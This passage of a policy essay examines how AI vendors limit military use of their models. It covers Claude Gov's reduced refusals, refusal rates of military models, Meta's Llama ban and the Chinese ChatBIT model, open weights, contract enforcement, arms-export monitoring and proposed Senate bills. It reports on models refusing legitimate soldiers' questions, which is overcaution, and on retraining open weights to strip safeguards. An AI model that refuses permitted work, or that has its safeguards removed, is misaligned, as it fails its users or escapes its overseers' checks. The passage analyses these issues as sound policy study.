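This change is sensible. A model on the open internet should handle a document marked "secret" cautiously because the user may have stolen it, but an intelligence analyst reads such documents every day. Read narrowly, Anthropic's statement covers only this problem. It does not establish that Claude Gov is also more willing to help choose targets, and the company gives no refusal rates for different kinds of request. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but different models can get different results on the same tests.

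A contract's limits stay the same when the vendor supplies a model that refuses less. If the contract already allowed intelligence analysis, the new version removes an obstacle to permitted work. If the contract forbids choosing targets, doing so is still a breach even when the model no longer refuses, but the vendor has removed one of the few safeguards that still worked where it could not see the prompts.

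Military training alone may not reduce refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model that EdgeRunner AI built from an open OpenAI model, answered 3.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, the same share as the OpenAI model. EdgeRunner Medium, built from a model by the French firm Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent. A government model can therefore keep the refusals that another company trained into the original, which helps explain why a customer might ask for "minimal refusal rates", as the Department of Defense did in its dealings with OpenAI.

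### When a refusal puts soldiers at risk

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question, because the soldier may be in danger and need the answer quickly. Suppose a patrol finds a wired box beside a road, and a soldier asks how that kind of trigger works and how far back to move the villagers. A model trained to decline questions about bombs might refuse, and the patrol could lose minutes finding another source.

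The results from Johns and colleagues support part of this argument. Refusals were rare but tended to occur on serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, although the questions were about following the rules. A commander who relied on the model for those rules could be refused an answer when they most needed it.

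In the same test, however, wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals. The best models refused almost no questions but still got nearly 5 per cent of them wrong, and a soldier may be slower to notice a confident mistake than a refusal. An army can also test for refusals before an operation and keep a manual or a specialist available for the subjects on which the model refuses to answer. That would reduce the danger but not remove it, because no test covers every way a frightened person might phrase a question.

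The argument is much weaker for work that isn't urgent. If a model refuses to search purchased phone records for people who attended a protest, the analyst at headquarters can wait while a lawyer considers the request. But the same model may serve both the analyst and the patrol, and a request doesn't always show which of them sent it. A vendor could supply a separate version for each job, but it would have to trust the customer to use each version only for its intended job.

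### Meta's ban on military use of Llama

A vendor has even less control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Meta distributed its Llama models this way, under a licence that restricted their use.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which it lists among activities that risk death or injury. It gives an email address for reporting violations. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes that version's acceptable use policy part of the agreement.

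In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT that they had built on Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that the team had trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

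A Meta executive, Molly Montgomery, told the reporters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The breach was unusually clear because the ban was public and the researchers named the model they had used. Reporters could find it because the team had published a paper, which a secret project would not have done.

The military value of ChatBIT is less clear. The paper did not establish whether anyone had put the model into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic systems from the air.

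### The exception for US agencies and allies

Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to the US agencies and contractors that its policy had excluded. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the decision as an exception to the policy. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among Meta's partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

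Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models and that the world would be safer if American ones became the standard. He did not mention ChatBIT, and the timing alone does not show that it prompted the decision. Meta had set the ban itself and could lift it for whomever it chose. The Chinese use of Llama was therefore a breach of Meta's policy, while the American use followed a change in that policy, even though both involved adapting the model for military planning.

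By September 2025 Meta had extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The posted Llama 3 policy still contained the general ban in August 2026, so someone who read only that page would conclude that the US Army could not use the model.

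### Why Meta has nothing to switch off

Suppose Meta learned that a foreign laboratory was using Llama to plan air strikes. It could withdraw the licence, complain publicly or sue, but the model would keep running because the laboratory has the weights on its own computers. Unlike a Starlink terminal, the weights work without any connection to the company that made them. Removing Llama from Meta's website would not help much, because other companies distribute copies.

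Meta would also struggle to discover the use. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that Meta "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless a user shares or publishes them. The same page gives the example of an electric company that wants to manage Burlington's power grid with Llama, which the policy forbids. If the electric company did so without telling Meta, Meta would have no routine way of knowing.

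Governments may see this as an advantage. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, recommended Llama to them because they can adapt it with secret data, host it at various classification levels and run it on devices in the field, all without sending sensitive information through an outside AI company. The vendor is least able to enforce its usage limits under these conditions.

The licence still has some force against an American contractor, which has assets that a US court can reach and a reputation to protect, but much less against a Chinese military institute. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the file can train the model further and change how it responds. A 2023 US executive order on AI warned that open release could lead to the "removal of safeguards within the model".

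### Open weights in 2026

Meta has since released models on different terms. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called the new terms "markedly different from Llama" in Saini (2026), *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. An army could use Muse Glimmer for intelligence work without breaching the licence, so this would be a case where the terms were never narrow.

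Muse Spark Open, a far larger model, followed on 15 October under Meta's own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions limited commercial terms and says the model received additional safety training because its weights are open. The model can run on two desktop computers, so a military unit could use it without a data centre or a cloud contract. The extra training may deter casual misuse, but Meta encourages users to customise the model and cannot supervise their changes.

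The vendor last has full control over a model like this when it decides whether to release the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August that the company's independent directors would get the power to approve its safety criteria for releases. Outside checks are weaker. Sources told Reuters that the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, had already complained that international forums were paying too little attention to military uses of open models.

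A stricter American licence would now have less effect on China's military than it might have had in 2024. By August 2026, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivalled the best American systems, according to Reuters. A team building a successor to ChatBIT could start from one of those models without Meta's permission.

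## What makes a use clause enforceable

Meta's ban on military use was clear enough for reporters to recognise a breach, but Meta had no way to make the Chinese researchers stop. A use clause will probably fail unless it makes clear what counts as a breach, breaches can be detected, the vendor has a right to act on them, the remedy matters to the customer, and the vendor is willing to use it.

Suppose the customer in the earlier translation example is a US defence agency and the vendor wants to limit the model to the relief teams' paperwork. The clauses below are invented.

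| Requirement | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| A precise term | The agency will use the service for humanitarian purposes. | The agency will translate only claim forms, delivery notes and letters sent to its relief teams. It will not translate intercepted communications for any reason. |
| Detection | The agency will comply with the vendor's policies. | The agency will record the source of every document. A security-cleared auditor will check 200 requests each quarter against the originals. |
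| A right to act | The parties will discuss concerns in good faith. | The vendor may suspend any account that the auditor reports. Other accounts will continue. |
| A remedy | The vendor may seek damages. | The account stays closed until the auditor confirms that the use has ended and the agency has deleted the translations. |
| A willing vendor | The vendor may act at its discretion. | The vendor must suspend the account within five days of the auditor's report, which also goes to the congressional defence committees. |

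The stronger clauses rely on an auditor because the vendor may be unable to read the requests and the agency has a motive to overlook its own breaches.

### Writing a term that a customer can breach

A use clause can be too vague to enforce, as one American arms sale shows. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Defence officials reported that a foreign government might be using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation, because the sales agreement "had not clearly defined limitations on the use of the aircraft". The department told the US embassy to clarify the requirements.

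A list of permitted uses avoids this problem better than a list of bans, which allows whatever its drafters failed to foresee. If the contract names the documents that the agency may translate, both sides must agree to a change before it can translate any others. This is inconvenient, since a relief team that receives a hospital's list of medicines would have to ask for an amendment before translating it.

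The contract should also settle whose interpretation of the term applies while the parties disagree. OpenAI's March 2026 ban on domestic surveillance begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman reads this as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon, which applies those laws day to day. The two sides may agree now on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but the government could later change its interpretation.

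### Detecting a breach by sampling

A sample of 200 requests a quarter is small, but it would catch a large change of use. If a share *p* of requests is improper, a random sample of *n* requests contains at least one improper request with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent are improper, a sample of 200 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 per cent are improper, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 requests to raise it to 95 per cent.

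Even at half an hour each, 3,000 checks would take 1,500 hours a quarter, or about three full-time auditors. The earlier example of a vendor checking every alert needed 113 reviewers. Unlike a classifier, an auditor can also ask where a document came from. The sample has to come from the service's own records, because an officer who wants to hide a request will leave it out of the agency's log.

Without an audit, a vendor may need luck to discover that a customer has broken a use clause. Microsoft, for example, suspended services to Unit 8200 only after a newspaper had told it what to look for.

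### Acting against a government customer

A vendor has fewer options against the US government than against a private company. The government can end a contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary procurement contract, a contractor that objects usually has to keep performing and pursue its claim later under the Contract Disputes Act. A decision may come months or years after the disputed use, and the remedy is usually money.

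Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a use clause because the vendor loses little money from the breach. Suppose an agency paid $2 million for a year of translation and used 5 per cent of its requests to translate intercepted calls, which the contract prohibited. The vendor received its full fee, so it could claim at most something like the price of a broader licence. Its damages would not include the harm to the people whose calls the agency translated.

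Other transaction agreements, the form the department used for its 2025 AI prototypes, are outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties can write their own dispute procedure, with faster or stronger remedies than the Act offers. If they don't, the vendor lacks even the Act's slow procedure. A vendor whose model reaches the department through an integrator may have no direct claim against the government, only one against the integrator.

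Secrecy makes any of these claims harder to prove. The best evidence of a breach may be a classified request, and the government decides which of the vendor's lawyers can read it.

The vendor can threaten to end the contract, but ending it also withdraws the model from permitted work, and by then the forbidden use has already happened. Suspending individual accounts is more proportionate, though the Project Nimbus contract reportedly rules out suspension. In the United States, a vendor may not be free to end the contract either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

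US national-security agencies would probably refuse the suspension clause in the table. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum told them to make sure no vendor can disable a system they depend on. They might accept a suspension that a government auditor had to approve first, but the vendor would then give up its right to act independently.

### Whether the vendor will use its rights

A contract cannot make a vendor want to confront a large customer. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A vendor that enforces its limits may therefore lose the work to a competitor that allows the same use. Since Anthropic's exclusion from defence work, vendors also have to consider what the government might do to the rest of their business.

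Good drafting can make enforcement depend less on the vendor's courage. If the vendor "may" act under the contract, its managers have to defend every suspension to the customer as their own choice, but they can point to the contract if the vendor "must" act on an auditor's report. The vendor and the customer could still quietly agree to waive that duty, which is why the invented clause also requires the report to go to Congress.

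### Why the people harmed usually cannot sue

The people with the strongest reason to enforce a limit are usually not parties to the contract. For example, the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored had no contract with Microsoft. Under American law, an outsider can generally enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give outsiders that right, and courts seldom find that intention in government contracts.

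In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a California county could not enforce agreements between drug makers and the federal government. The agreements capped the prices that drug makers could charge certain clinics, and the county, which ran such clinics, had sued over alleged overcharging. It lost because the agreements only restated duties from a statute that gave clinics no right to sue. An American who tried to enforce OpenAI's surveillance clause would face a similar objection, because much of the clause refers to existing law.

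A contract could expressly let outsiders sue, but neither a vendor nor a ministry has much reason to invite lawsuits. People can still sue the government over the surveillance itself, under the Constitution or a statute, but they must first show standing, which most earlier challengers to intelligence programmes could not do.

### Contracts and legislation

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement was never meant to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force. Unlike a statute, which goes through public debate and applies to everyone it covers, a contract binds only the companies and agencies that sign it, and they can change it privately. A public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, prompted OpenAI's March amendments, rather than a formal legal review. The administration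 is also removing many of the standard procurement rules, so the terms of each deal matter more.

The usual defense of contractual limits is that they are available now. A vendor can add a clause in a week, while Congress may take years to pass a law. If vendors set no limits in the meantime, only the old surveillance statutes and the department's own policies would protect the public. Tillipman herself thinks OpenAI's control over its safety software may be the most meaningful protection in its deal.

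For use by the US government, her argument is stronger. A statutory ban would still bind the department if it switched from Anthropic to a more accommodating company. It would also give courts and congressional committees a specific rule to enforce. The case for contracts is better when the customer is foreign. American surveillance law did not govern how Unit 8200 used Azure, but Microsoft's terms gave the company grounds to stop that use.

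### How the United States checks exported arms

The United States has long combined contracts with state power when it sells weapons abroad. A foreign government that buys American arms agrees to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure, and not pass them on without permission. The United States checks these promises through a system called end-use monitoring. If the president or Congress determines that a buyer has substantially violated the agreement, US law can bar that buyer from further transfers.

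The Department of Defense monitors arms that the government itself transfers through its Golden Sentry programme. The department's staff at US embassies must make at least one routine check each quarter, usually during other work. One official noticed American vehicles with markings that suggested the buyer had passed them to an unauthorised unit. For more sensitive items, such as missiles, inspectors also examine how the buyer stores them and count them by serial number once a year. One official said he also looked for broken seals on the missile containers.

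The State Department checks commercial arms exports before and after shipment through a programme called Blue Lantern. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that 123 of the 341 cases closed in fiscal 2024, or 36 per cent, had unfavourable results. The firm's next summary, *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, gives 27 per cent of more than 350 cases for fiscal 2025. Officials aim the checks at suspicious applications and reports of diversion, according to an older account by the Federation of American Scientists, so these percentages are not rates of misuse across all exports.

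Refusal to cooperate was the leading cause of unfavourable results in both years, with 32 cases in 2024 and 55 in 2025. The State Department may respond by denying a licence or adding the buyer to a watch list, even if nobody can prove misuse. Vendors could similarly treat a refused audit as a breach.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security checks exported goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The bureau's investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies that year. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay a $95 million penalty for exporting chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China. Penalties like this give exporters a strong reason to vet their customers, but they work much better against companies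 that American courts can reach than against a foreign army.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) found that the Golden Sentry programme checks whether a buyer still has the equipment and stores it safely, but not how the buyer uses it. Between 2018 and 2021, Guatemalan officials allegedly misused jeeps from the Department of Defense several times, and in one case the department concluded that they had sent the jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. Checking serial numbers would have shown only that Guatemala still had the jeeps. US officials said they learned of misuse mainly through reports from third parties.

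GAO recommended studying whether the programme gives reasonable assurance about purpose. Three years later, in December 2025, officials said they were still working with the State Department to carry out the study.

GAO's 2025 audit found that the State Department often failed to act on the warnings it had. The Department of Defense was tracking 158 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed whether most of the other incidents required a report. Twenty-three of the 53 open investigations concerned incidents reported more than three years earlier. One official did not remember a report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

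The auditors also selected 12 incidents in 12 countries, and US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. An open investigation does not prove a violation, and the 12 cases were not a representative sample. But the threat of losing future sales can hardly deter buyers if sales continue during long investigations. The remedy can work when officials use it. After one confirmed violation, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

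The State Department accepted all six of the audit's recommendations, though The Intercept (2025) points out that GAO cannot force an agency to carry them out.

AI would be harder to monitor in this way because an officer can put a language model to a new use without moving anything, whereas a missile has a serial number and sits in one place. There is also no outside state to do the checking when the US military is the customer, so if the Department of Defense did the monitoring, it would be inspecting its own use of Claude.

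### Bans before Congress

Several senators have proposed writing limits into law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI. *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), a one-page summary of one of them, says the bill would ban the department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or operate lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The last two bans resemble the limits Anthropic tried to keep. The summary does not define "mass surveillance", and if the statute didn't either, officials could dispute the term's meaning much as they did in Anthropic's contract.

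The proposal that has advanced furthest is in the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that these systems record how they select targets. The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills.

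The rules would cover weapons that fire on their own, and Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they would also require some governance of AI that helps plan strikes (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). This could bring the Maven Smart System under the law even though a commander makes the final decision.

The House passed its version in July. The House draft had lacked the Senate committee's stronger rules on human oversight, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Also in July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the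 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

Congress has so far enacted internal oversight. An earlier defence act created a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on advanced AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Neither body's job is to stop a particular use, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget.

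### Audits, notice and publication

Other proposals would make breaches easier to find. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require detailed records of military decisions and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Whistleblower protection could help an engineer with a security clearance who sees a forbidden use but is not allowed to tell the vendor. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be useful for safety but might miss use drift, because a model that accurately translates phone calls it was not supposed to translate has not malfunctioned.

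Arms export law is a better model for reporting to legislatures. The State Department must promptly tell Congress when it learns that a substantial violation "may have occurred", without waiting to confirm it. A similar duty for AI would alert legislators who can read classified files and cut off funding. GAO's findings suggest that such a duty would also need deadlines and clear criteria, since officials can otherwise leave incidents unassessed for years.

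Independent audits have made less progress than internal ones. In Missouri, the police audit their own licence-plate searches each month. The Senate committee proposes that the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Such testing also would not establish what officers use the systems for.

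Purpose-bound accounts would tie each login to a task, such as relief paperwork, and to the files needed for it. An officer who wanted to translate intercepted calls would have to use another account or get someone to change the permissions, and either would leave a record. Flock's planned case codes are a step in this direction, though no federal law requires them.

Mandatory notice would require a customer to report a change of scope, such as a new unit, data source or kind of task, before it happened. This is less burdensome than asking permission, and it would not put a software company in the chain of command. For secret work, the notice could go to a cleared auditor or a congressional committee instead of the vendor. The Senate committee's published proposals do not appear to include such a duty. Microsoft has promised to re-examine its policies when a project's scope changes, but the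 promise is voluntary and depends on the company finding out about the change.

Publishing the contracts would have few drawbacks and would settle several disputes over what the limits were. Governments could black out technical details and leave the permitted uses readable. Most of what the public knows about the US agreements still comes from extracts released by the companies and from documents that The Intercept obtained by suing. But a published contract would not show how the military uses a model. Just Security reports that the public learned of the contribution of xAI's Grok to work in Maven during the Iran war from a sworn statement in a lawsuit. In the statement, the Pentagon's AI chief credited that work with helping to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".
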